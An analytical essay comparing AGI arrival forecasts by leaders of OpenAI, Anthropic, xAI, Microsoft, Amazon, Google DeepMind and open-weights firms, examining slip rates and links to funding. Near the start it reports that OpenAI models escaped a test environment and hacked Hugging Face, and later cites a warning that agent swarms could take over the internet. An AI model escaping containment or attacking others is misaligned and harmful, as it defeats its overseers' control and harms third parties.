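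In the summer of 2026 Altman's language became more excited and less consistent. On a podcast released on July 25 he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," meaning the point at which AI can improve itself. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) places the remark days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In remarks from about the start of September, which Marcus reproduces, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory" to superintelligence, but that he now thought it might happen. Yet about a year earlier he had told Die Welt that something he could call superintelligence was perhaps two years off, which conflicts with his later account unless he doesn't consider two years short-term.

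Within a few days, OpenAI's leaders gave three incompatible impressions of AGI. Altman called it "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to the personal blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). At the launch of Astra, Brockman then welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI, with an internal system expected before the end of 2026.

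Dropping the term "AGI" could help Altman, because vaguer language makes it harder to hold him to his suggestion that AGI would arrive by January 2029. But OpenAI was also publicly committing to a March 2028 date for a more specific system, which it would not have done if it wanted only to escape scrutiny, because a specific target is easier to check.

### Amodei's extrapolation

Amodei's first well-known date was also his most hedged. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2025 he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were close, and expected them in two to three years, between early 2027 and early 2028.

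A year later, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates and working at machine speed. He wrote that the critical period for building it was "very likely" to fall within the next several years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also thought that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its successors. That window again runs from early 2027 to early 2028, but for a different ability.

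Amodei argues that AI capabilities have risen smoothly for years, even as public opinion swings every few months between excitement and the conviction that AI has hit a wall. As an example, he observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also argues that if AI does more of the work of building the next AI, progress should be faster than the past trend.

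Amodei's argument, like Musk's, doesn't show how far along the curve the threshold lies. A model can write most of a firm's code while people still decide what to build, and speeding up only some of the steps leaves the others as bottlenecks. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. Amodei's "could" and "may" are therefore appropriate, but they also make his forecasts difficult to refute, because even if powerful AI arrives in 2035, he can say he allowed for it.

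Amodei issued his shortest forecast in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He warned that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (the wording in the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He was describing a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

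This is a forecast of a dangerous ability, not of AGI by September 2027, because a system might have that ability well before it is better than leading experts in most fields. Amodei was also describing what could happen without a slowdown, as Choe (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*. If the laboratories slow down and no swarm appears, that could be because the warning worked or because it was wrong.

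### How the three speak

Musk usually gives an unqualified date or announces AGI's arrival, OpenAI gives a deadline for a product, and Amodei gives a range with a caveat. None of the statements described here includes a numerical probability. "Probably", "very likely" and "I'd be very surprised" all suggest more than even odds, but "very likely" could mean 70% to one speaker and 95% to another.

The slip rate of a forecast is the number of years its date moves later for each year that passes. It is 0 if the date stays fixed and 1 if the date is always the same distance away. Musk's date for AI exceeding all humans moved from 2029 to 2031, or by about 2.3 years, between statements about 2.3 years apart, a slip rate of about 1. OpenAI's date for an automated researcher stayed in 2028 for the eleven months from October 2025 to September 2026, a rate of 0. Amodei's window also did not change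 between January 2025 and January 2026, if his two descriptions refer to roughly the same stage of progress. Altman's date for superintelligence moved earlier. In September 2024 he put it "a few thousand days" away, or 2030 at the earliest, and a year later his remarks suggested about 2027.

An honest forecaster also moves a date back when progress disappoints, so a high slip rate doesn't prove exaggeration. But Musk made his second five-year forecast after two years of rapid progress, and he didn't explain what had gone more slowly than he expected. All three firms depended heavily on outside capital at some point in these years, so that dependence alone can't explain why Musk's dates slip while the other two firms' dates mostly hold. Personal habit better explains the difference.

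Journalists also remove hedges, which makes the leaders sound more alike. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei believes AI will beat humans at almost everything "by 2027", but links to an Ars Technica article whose headline uses "could" and "shortly after 2027". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, keeps the six to twelve months in the headline but shortens them to half a year in the opening sentence. Comparing firms by headlines would produce earlier and firmer dates than the speakers gave, at least for the two most careful speakers.

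### Do the dates cluster around funding?

OpenAI is the best test case because its leaders made many statements between several financial events. These events were a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, a restructuring in October 2025 that made it easier to raise capital, another funding round in March 2026, and an attempt to raise at least $30 billion in September 2026. The table shows whether each statement came in the same month as one of these events or in the month before or after.

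| Made | Statement | In or next to a month with an event? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | No |
| June 2025 | The takeoff has started | No |
| September 2025 | Models that do what people can't by 2030 | Yes |
| October 2025 | Automated researcher by 2028 | Yes, on the day of the restructuring |
| June 2026 | AI may do much of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | No |
| July 2026 | "In the singularity" | No |
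| About September 1, 2026 | Superintelligence may be on a short-term trajectory | Yes |
| September 3, 2026 | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Yes, at the launch of Astra |
| September 6, 2026 | Strong progress toward an automated researcher | Yes |

Five of the nine statements came in a month with an event or in a month next to one. Of the 23 months from January 2025 to November 2026, 12 meet that description, so 4.7 statements would be expected by chance, and there is no sign of clustering. A narrower test looks worse for OpenAI, because four of the nine statements came in the same month as an event, compared with about 1.6 expected by chance. However, three of those four came within a week of one another around the launch of Astra. If that week is counted as a single occasion, the result is two out of seven, compared with an expected 1.2.

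The statements cluster more clearly around launches than around funding. Ordinary publicity can explain this, since companies give interviews when they have something to sell and reporters ask about AGI when a new model appears. Nine statements are also too few to rule out a modest effect, and they are the ones the press noticed, so the sample overrepresents weeks with a lot of AI news.

OpenAI did have a reason to impress investors that month. In August both it and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Altman admitted in Heath's article that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be. OpenAI also worded its research goal tentatively in June and more firmly in September, which fits the incentive explanation.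 But the date didn't change, and by September OpenAI had a new result to report. Technical news also explains the January 2025 statements better than funding does. Altman and Amodei both became more confident within weeks of OpenAI announcing o3, a model trained to reason through hard problems.

Amodei's statements are fewer, and each came before a funding round or listing. He made one in January 2025, weeks before Anthropic closed a round that valued it at more than $60 billion. His January 2026 essay came shortly before the $380 billion valuation of February, and the September warning came ten weeks before the listing. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, raises money so often that this timing proves little. Musk's run of statements in 2026 mostly followed SpaceX's listing in June. He may still have wanted to move the price, because companies have legal reasons to limit what they say before a listing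 and he still owned a great deal of stock afterward.

The content of the September warning is more informative than its timing. A chief executive about to sell shares would not normally propose slowing his product's improvement, and Anthropic committed to the first part of Amodei's three-part plan without waiting for its rivals. This looks like a sacrifice that makes the warning more credible, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic's models ranked first or close to it, and a leader loses less than its pursuers if everyone slows down. A warning that the technology may soon be able to seize the internet also gives investors reason to think it is powerful.

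### Answers to the charge of hype

Marcus says Musk's forecasts miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction", and he thinks reporters go as easy on Altman as they do on Musk. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement for Anthropic.

Amodei acknowledges the accusation in the September essay, writing that Anthropic has informed the public about risks even when this got it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it has tried to put prudence ahead of profit. He also concedes that commercial incentives can make the risks more acute. His answer relies on character, which outsiders can't check. People who gave up jobs in the industry offer better support, because they have less reason to flatter a company's prospects. According to Choe, Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team that month, wrote that many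 safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race to build superintelligence. His departure suggests that people inside the laboratories take superintelligence seriously, though not that they share Amodei's dates.

OpenAI has responded by publishing measurements. According to its September 6 report, AI agents do 3.1 days of work for every working day of its human researchers, but a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A company interested only in hype could have left out the second figure. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman insists safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. He postponed the company's listing until 2027 while it focused on safety, but he still had to persuade private investors, from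 whom OpenAI was seeking $30 billion.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million against the 2024 prediction and again against the 2026 one, and he says Musk replied to neither offer. A million dollars is roughly a millionth of Musk's fortune, so accepting would have shown little about what he believes, but it would have required him to agree on a definition of AGI and a date.

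## What Microsoft, Amazon and Google say about arrival

The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon often talk about AI but seldom say when AGI will arrive. Such statements are usually called "guarded", and they take four forms. Some leaders decline to give a date. Some replace the date with an economic test, under which AGI has arrived only when it shows up in growth figures. Some describe what customers are buying instead. Others give a range so wide that nobody could prove it wrong for ten years.

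Satya Nadella of Microsoft relies on an economic test, which is about the technology's effects. Andy Jassy of Amazon relies on customer demand, which is mostly a fact about the present. Of the three companies' leaders, only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts when AGI will arrive. He gave a wide range in January 2026, but by October his date was about as near as the challengers' dates.

### Nadella's growth test

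In February 2025 Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that companies declaring their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%", and for rich countries he named 5% a year after inflation. He reasoned that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect comparable growth.

An economy that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years, while one that grows by 3%, roughly the world's recent pace, takes 23. Patel put the extra output at about $10 trillion a year and argued that such growth would require AI to do or support a large share of human work. Nadella's test is probably harder to pass than the definition in OpenAI's charter, because software could outperform people at most paid work for years before companies reorganized enough for the world economy to reach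 10% growth. A war or a financial crisis could also hold growth down, however good the software was.

Nadella did not say when he expected the test to be met. Patel asked him twice whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive. The first time, he said that people would have to trust such systems and the law would have to settle who is liable for them. The second time, he said that a stable democracy needs workers as well as investors to earn a return. Both times he gave conditions for using the technology without saying when it would exist.

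Patel then asked whether AI would ever do all the cognitive work that people do on computers. Nadella replied that such work keeps changing. If an AI agent sorts his email, he moves on to reviewing the drafts it recommends, and if AI learns to do that too, "there will be a third thing". By this reasoning, AI can never match people at every cognitive task, because people keep adding new ones. Patel objected that horses also kept a few uses after the car arrived, but almost nobody employs them now. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years and could learn to value other kinds. He was addressing what people will do for a living, and didn't explain why AI couldn't learn each new task as quickly as people invent it.

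In a 2017 book, which Patel quoted to him, Nadella wrote that people might be "birthing a new species" whose intelligence may have no upper limit. Microsoft invested in OpenAI two years later. The evidence above should therefore not be read as a sign that he thinks AI will stay weak.

Nadella's later remarks were similar, though he came closer to a timeline when Patel interviewed him again in November 2025 for *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. According to Trencseni's summary in *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* (2025), he thought AI could compress the Industrial Revolution's productivity gains from about 200 years into 20 to 25. He also called AI a "cognitive amplifier", a tool that extends what people can do. In a blog post looking ahead to 2026, he wrote that the industry was in "the opening miles of a marathon" and that much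 remained unpredictable (quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for consensus about AI*).

Satya Nadella announced a "new paradigm" in a June 2026 keynote, according to *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again* (Herrera, 2026). Ten days later, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026) quoted him as saying that "everyone is a stakeholder" in AI. He makes no claim about AGI in either phrase.

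### Jassy's customers

In his April 2025 letter to shareholders, Jassy asks whether AI will really have as much impact as some people claim, "and when". He answers that generative AI will reinvent virtually every customer experience. On timing, he says only that companies already use AI to save money on customer service and translation, and that it will "increasingly" change coding, search and shopping.

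On an earnings call that July, as Amazon's share price fell in after-hours trading, Jassy spent eight minutes defending the position of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing*). Investors doubted Amazon's plan for AI, and a prediction about AGI would not have reassured them.

Jassy does make long-range forecasts. In March 2026 he told employees that he had long expected AWS to reach annual sales of about $300 billion in roughly ten years, and that AI gave it a chance of reaching at least $600 billion, according to The Manila Times' *Amazon CEO sees AI doubling prior AWS sales projections to $600 billion* (2026). Doubling the sales target over the same ten years would require AWS to grow between 7 and 8 percentage points faster every year. He treated AI as a source of extra growth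 in an existing business, whereas Altman and Musk describe a change so large that business forecasts would mean little afterward.

Jassy's letter of April 2026 is more combative. He asks whether people overrate AI, whether it is a bubble and whether it will earn good returns, and answers "no, no, and yes", at least for Amazon. He points out that AWS's AI services had annualized revenue of $15 billion in the first quarter, and that two large customers had asked to buy all the 2026 capacity on Graviton, Amazon's own processor, according to GeekWire. Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's 2025 shareholder letter* (2026) adds that AWS can earn money from new capacity as soon as it comes online. Jassy is arguing that the investment pays off with existing AI, so his case doesn't depend on reaching AGI.

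In June 2026, he called AI "the most transformative technology of our lifetime" on Indian television (CEOInterviews.AI, 2026). He expected it to replace some jobs and create others that nobody has thought of yet.

None of these statements gives a date for AGI. That fits the claim that firms that depend less on AGI give fewer dates, although Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. But a chief executive's statements can't represent the views of a whole company. Amazon has had a research organization with AGI in its name, and scientists there may discuss dates even though Jassy doesn't.

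### Hassabis's changing range

Google is harder to classify because it is a cloud company whose models rank near the top. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, which is one of the strictest definitions in the industry. In his proposed "Einstein test," researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

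The table converts his forecasts into calendar years.

| When he spoke | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "Probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| January 2026 | "Five to 10 years" | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| August 2026 | "Close at hand" | None given |
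| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis gave the first forecast in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said then that AI systems were still far from inventing their own scientific hypotheses, which he had always treated as a benchmark for AGI. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he sounded much more cautious. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called the systems of the day "nowhere near" AGI and said they might need one or two more breakthroughs. They still couldn't learn well from a few examples or keep learning over time, and their memory and planning were weak. A forecast that depends on breakthroughs should have a wide range, because nobody can predict when they will happen.

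At Davos Hassabis also put the chance of AGI "within the decade" at 50%. Heads of leading laboratories rarely give numerical probabilities, but this one is ambiguous, and neither reading fits well with his own range of five to ten years. If he meant by the end of 2030, he was giving even odds that AGI would arrive before that range began. If he meant within ten years, he was giving even odds that AGI would not arrive by the end of it.

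Hassabis's dates moved nearer through 2026. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports the April forecast, along with his view that computing power was then the biggest bottleneck. In May he closed a Google conference by saying that people would look back and realize they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He explained the line at Stanford that week, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published a month later. The automatic transcript gives his date as "20, 30", which in context clearly means 2030. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that by October Hassabis was telling The Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

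The size of the change in Hassabis's forecast depends on the starting point. The Journal's profile compared the October forecast with one of three to five years from earlier in 2026, which makes the change about a year and a half. The middle of his range moved from 2033 at Davos to 2029 nine months later, but that was almost the same as in January 2025. A slip rate calculated from only the first and last forecasts would be less than 0.2, which would wrongly suggest that Hassabis had been steady.

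At Stanford he explained the change by saying that AI agents had become useful in people's work that year and that several things had arrived sooner than he expected. He also said that society needed to hear this because it didn't have long to prepare. According to 澎湃新闻, he based the October forecast partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs.

Although Google is rich and doesn't depend on AGI, Hassabis also leads Isomorphic, which needs outside capital. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, the month of the "foothills" speech, and has raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors in total. But its investors are betting on AI that designs drugs, and Hassabis has argued for years that specialized systems can do this before AGI exists. A nearer AGI date would help the company only by adding to the general excitement about AI.

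*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Google's next Gemini model was months late and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and wrote to the staff that AGI was close. A laboratory that is losing researchers has reason to tell those who remain that the goal is near. Some models of early product announcements also predict that firms exaggerate more when they fall behind. Neither point explains why his dates had begun to move in the spring, before most of this news. They also kept moving after he stopped running DeepMind day to day. Altman and Amodei became more urgent in the same months, which suggests that all three were reacting to the same technical progress.

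### Several answers from one company

At Stanford, Hassabis said some of his rivals were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and he suspected "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things". This is the incentive explanation, but Hassabis competes with the people he is accusing. He had also just made a confident forecast himself, giving an arrival date with a margin of one year, though his criticism was mainly about predictions of what AI will do to society.

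Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, who interviewed Hassabis, suggested that Google's press team might not have liked the "foothills" line, and Hassabis did not dispute this. Michael Parekh, a newsletter writer, also found such talk unexpected from Google. If Levin was right, Hassabis gained nothing with his employer by making the forecast, which would make it more believable, but the evidence is only a passing remark by Levin.

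When Alphabet announced its August reshuffle, chief executive Sundar Pichai emphasized strong demand for Gemini, whose app had passed 950 million monthly users, while Hassabis wrote that AGI was close, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that Pichai also said the changes would accelerate AGI. But he used the term to name a goal and supported his case by pointing to customers, much as Jassy does.

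The differences inside Google are as large as those between companies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived by 2023, and Shane Legg has given even odds for 2028 for well over a decade, according to Frontier Voices' *Predictions*. In January 2026 Hassabis's range started in 2031, at least eight years after Agüera y Arcas's date. Amodei, speaking with him at Davos, expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, so the gap between their companies was three to eight years. Much of the spread inside Google comes from definitions, because Agüera y Arcas uses one of the loosest and Hassabis one of the strictest. The same is true at Microsoft, where Nadella talks about decades of economic change, while Mustafa Suleyman, who led its AI division, gave white-collar work 18 months until full automation, in the words of a Fortune headline.

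A firm's dependence on AGI can't explain why its own executives disagree, but their different jobs explain more of the disagreement. Pichai, Nadella and Jassy run entire companies and speak to customers and shareholders about products. Hassabis built a laboratory to create AGI, and interviewers ask him how close it is. At OpenAI and Anthropic, one person does both jobs. Comparing Altman with Nadella therefore means comparing the head of an AI laboratory with the head of a software company, and some of the difference between their forecasts would remain even if both firms had the same finances.

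Hassabis is the better comparison for Altman and Amodei, and by October 2026 his dates resembled theirs. He then expected AGI, strictly defined, by late 2029. This is evidence against the part of the claim that says richer firms give later dates, since his laboratory has the richest parent company. The part that says richer firms stay silent about arrival is better supported, because the three chief executives of large cloud companies all talk mostly about something else.

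### Incentives or slow adoption

Incentives easily explain what Nadella and Jassy say, because their firms would gain little from an early date. Nadella told Patel that AI workloads were "manna from heaven" for cloud companies because they use so much computing and storage. Microsoft earns that money whether or not anyone calls the software AGI. Its agreement with OpenAI at the time also gave Nadella a reason to belittle self-declared milestones. Public companies may also limit what their employees do. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August after 27 years to start a research company, said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

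But these leaders may simply expect businesses to adopt AI slowly. Nadella has made this argument in detail. He described how a multinational company prepared its forecasts before email and spreadsheets, by sending faxes and memos between offices, and said that changing such processes is the real challenge. If he is right, a chief executive who plans for customers has little need to know when a laboratory will first build AGI.

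Nadella's forecast of 20 to 25 years is about the economy, and it can be correct whatever happens in the laboratories. If that period began in 2025, the economic transformation would finish between 2045 and 2050. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2029, which is 16 to 21 years earlier. The two men could therefore agree completely about the technology despite giving such different dates.

Hassabis and Nadella disagree about how much growth figures can show. Hassabis complained at Stanford that economists respond to AI by asking where it appears in GDP, when they should already be planning for something ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. Nadella wants to see the growth before he accepts the comparison. His test protects against hype, but governments that relied on it would be warned only after the change had begun.

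Jassy's reason for not discussing AGI is more likely his audience than slow adoption, because shareholders ask him about returns and market share. Digital Today reports that he compared AI with electricity, which took 40 years to spread, and said AI appears to be moving ten times faster, which would mean about four years. He may be thinking of how quickly people sign up for chatbots, which is much easier than reorganizing a company. Still, if he expects adoption to be that fast, he can't also cite slow adoption as his reason for not discussing AGI.

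Leaders at all three companies have claimed that AI will work about ten times faster than some earlier transformation. Nadella compares it with one that took 200 years, Hassabis with one that took a century and Jassy with one that took 40 years, which implies roughly 20, ten and four years respectively. Because they apply the same round number to different processes, it is probably a figure of speech, and it is a poor basis for an arrival date.

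An interviewer would need two dates from the same person, one for the technology's arrival and one for its effect on growth, to distinguish a sincere belief in slow adoption from a convenient silence. Patel came close to getting the first date from Nadella when he asked whether AI would ever take over the higher-level work that people move on to, and Nadella began his answer with "It may."

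## How open-weights firms describe the arrival of AGI

A firm that publishes a model's weights cannot stop competitors from running the same model and charging less. It has to earn money in other ways, such as selling computing power or adapting models for customers, or rely on investors and governments. A promise that it alone will soon own AGI would also seem inconsistent with giving its models away. Mistral in France and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in China all publish weights, but their leaders describe AGI very differently.

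### What publishing weights does to incentives

Since R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek has released every model under a license that lets anyone use it for free. A bank that installs one on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out. DeepSeek's income comes mainly from businesses that pay it to run the model for them. In February 2025 the company calculated that an average day of this service could bring in $562,027, or 545% more than it cost. That puts the cost at about $87,000 a day, so a competitor with the same costs could have charged 80% less and still made money.

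Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in 2026 that he "absolutely" didn't believe model companies could take most of the profit, because only time and cost separate them. The remark appears in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of a leaked recording that Liang has not confirmed.

In the shading model, a firm that expects a smaller share of the profit from AGI has a lower g, which is its gain from each year it moves its announced date earlier. Suppose AGI will earn its suppliers $100 billion a year, and investors value each year of earlier arrival at one more year of that profit. If investors believe a date one year earlier, a closed laboratory that expects to keep 30% of the profit gains $30 billion in value, while an open-weights firm that expects to keep 5% gains $5 billion. If a missed date harms both equally,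 the closed laboratory shades its date by six times as many years.

But a firm's share also depends on what else it sells. A cloud company may even benefit from free models, because people need computers to run them. A firm that trails its rivals may also prefer a distant date because, as ChinaTalk notes, it has an interest in the race being far from over. However, the models of early product announcements by Choi and colleagues and by Levy suggested that trailing firms exaggerate, so theory gives no clear prediction for a firm like DeepSeek.

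### Mistral and Alibaba

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has long been skeptical of AGI as a goal. In April 2024, the same week as Musk's forecasts for 2025 and 2029, Mensch told The New York Times that the industry's fascination with AGI was "very religious" (Fortune, 2024).

Arthur Mensch was milder about AGI in January 2026. Speaking about businesses on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, he said "you can't solve that with a single abstraction like AGI", but he accepted the term as a "north star" for improving a system over time, according to Global Advisors' *Quote*. A goal of that kind sets a direction and needs no arrival date. Six days later, at Davos, he argued that AI's value lies in customization and in control over where a model runs, as summarized in Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026).

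Mensch's business gives him reasons to talk this way. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans*, describes his focus on open source as a way to compete with richer rivals. Mistral's customers pay for models that are adapted to their work and that they control. A system that could do any job without adaptation would make some of that service unnecessary, so g could even be negative for Mistral. Mensch also appeals to sovereignty, the wish of European companies and governments not to depend on American technology. Here he does set a deadline, warning that Europe has a "two-year window" to build independent AI infrastructure, and this deadline creates urgency for something Mistral sells.

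Mensch's doubts may still be sincere. A founder who thinks AGI talk is religious would build a company that doesn't depend on AGI, which is the selection explanation in reverse. His skepticism hasn't kept investors away either. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, with Samsung Electronics leading the round, according to CEOInterviews.AI's *Arthur Mensch*.

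In a keynote on September 24, 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI, which he defined as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, "now appears inevitable". He described it as a step toward superintelligence, which he expected to arrive in three stages. AI first learns from people, then uses tools to act for them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. The last stage would require AI to learn directly from data about the physical world instead of from human summaries. Wu said AI was in the second stage and gave no date for the third, according to the full text in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*.

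Wu also explained in his keynote why a cloud company would give models away. He wanted Alibaba's Qwen models to become the "Android" of the AI era, a reference to the operating system Google lets phone makers use for free. The models would run on what he called super AI clouds, and he thought there might eventually be only five or six of these in the world. Wu therefore expects models to be plentiful and large-scale computing to be scarce. He can support open weights and still claim that a few companies will supply superintelligence, as long as he means the companies that own the data centers. Alibaba also keeps the weights of some models private, including Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, which it offered through its cloud.

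The plans he announced were less dramatic than his language. Alibaba would spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and he expected its data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is 26% growth a year. In the same speech he said that the amount of text AI models process was doubling every two to three months, which is at least a sixteenfold increase each year. More efficient chips could account for part of the difference, but a ten-year energy plan like this doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving by any particular date.

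According to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, the speech's title, "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", drove Alibaba's stock to historic levels. But Alibaba announced a partnership with Nvidia and new data centers abroad on the same day, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the talk of superintelligence.

Forty-four days later, at a conference in Wuzhen, Wu seemed to move AGI into the present. He named the three stages as the emergence of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports him as saying that the industry was entering the second stage and that AGI was now "a present reality", though those words may be the reporter's. In September he had called AGI inevitable and said that the world was already in the second stage, which he then called "autonomous action".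 If the report is accurate, his description of AGI changed from inevitable to present because he renamed that stage.

Alibaba's researchers were more cautious. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Qwen, said that progress was linear even though people experienced it as sudden, and that a breakthrough in AI memory would take at least another year. He added that meeting delivery requirements took most of his team's computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. This is roughly the reverse of Google, where the head of the laboratory forecasts AGI and the chief executive talks about customers. Alibaba also sometimes uses more modest terms. In May 2026 Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* offered customers products for the "agentic era".

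Mensch and Wu differ greatly in their enthusiasm for AGI, but neither forecasts a year for it, so they would look identical in a comparison based only on dates.

### DeepSeek's wide horizon

Liang gave the widest range of any leader in this comparison. Asked in July 2024 when AGI might arrive, he answered, "Maybe in 2 years, 5 years, or 10 years" (2026 to 2034), and added that it would happen within our lifetime. The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China* quotes the remark along with his view that open source is more a cultural act than a commercial one. AGI was already DeepSeek's stated mission, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes as approaching AGI "with curiosity".

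In 2026, DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. This broke his earlier principle of no fundraising, no stock market listing and no commercialization (Sinocism, 2026).

In a four-hour meeting with investors, Liang compared progress toward AGI to climbing a ladder. The previous year's rung was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps, and the current one was agents. The next would be continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. After that, AI might do everything people can and develop its own successors. Koutian Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, translates Liang's word for this as "singularity", though Liang immediately added that it would be gradual.

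An investor asked Liang when continual learning would be solved, and he replied that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked. Another asked whether AGI had a critical point. "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear," he said, because AI can speed up AI research. But he also said that general intelligence would become easy once continual learning was solved, so someone who expects a solution next year could agree with everything he said and still expect AGI very soon.

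Liang was willing to give dates for work whose steps he understood. He thought Chinese companies would largely solve their shortage of high-quality training data within a year, and he considered this mostly a matter of time. Sincere uncertainty therefore explains why he declined to give a date for an unsolved research problem better than a general habit of avoiding commitments does.

His answers are also hard to explain by incentives. A founder speaking privately to investors has an unusually strong reason to name a near date, but Liang didn't. He may have needed their goodwill less than most founders do, since he had supplied about 40% of the round. He also told them that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could concentrate on selling access to its existing models, which would be enough to support a listed company. A firm dependent on AGI could not offer that reassurance. According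 to ChinaTalk, Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests he had not intended the remarks as publicity.

### Moonshot and Zhipu

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, also describes AGI as a mission. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates a February 2024 interview in which he wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with the business philosophy of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, he quoted a conversation with his own model, Kimi, in which the reason given for continuing to develop AGI was that stopping would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* summarizes his view as AGI having "no finish line", which makes an arrival date meaningless.

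Yang did not name a year in any of these statements, but Moonshot still raised money easily. Its valuation rose from about $8 billion to $50 billion in roughly six months of 2026 as it prepared to list in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026).

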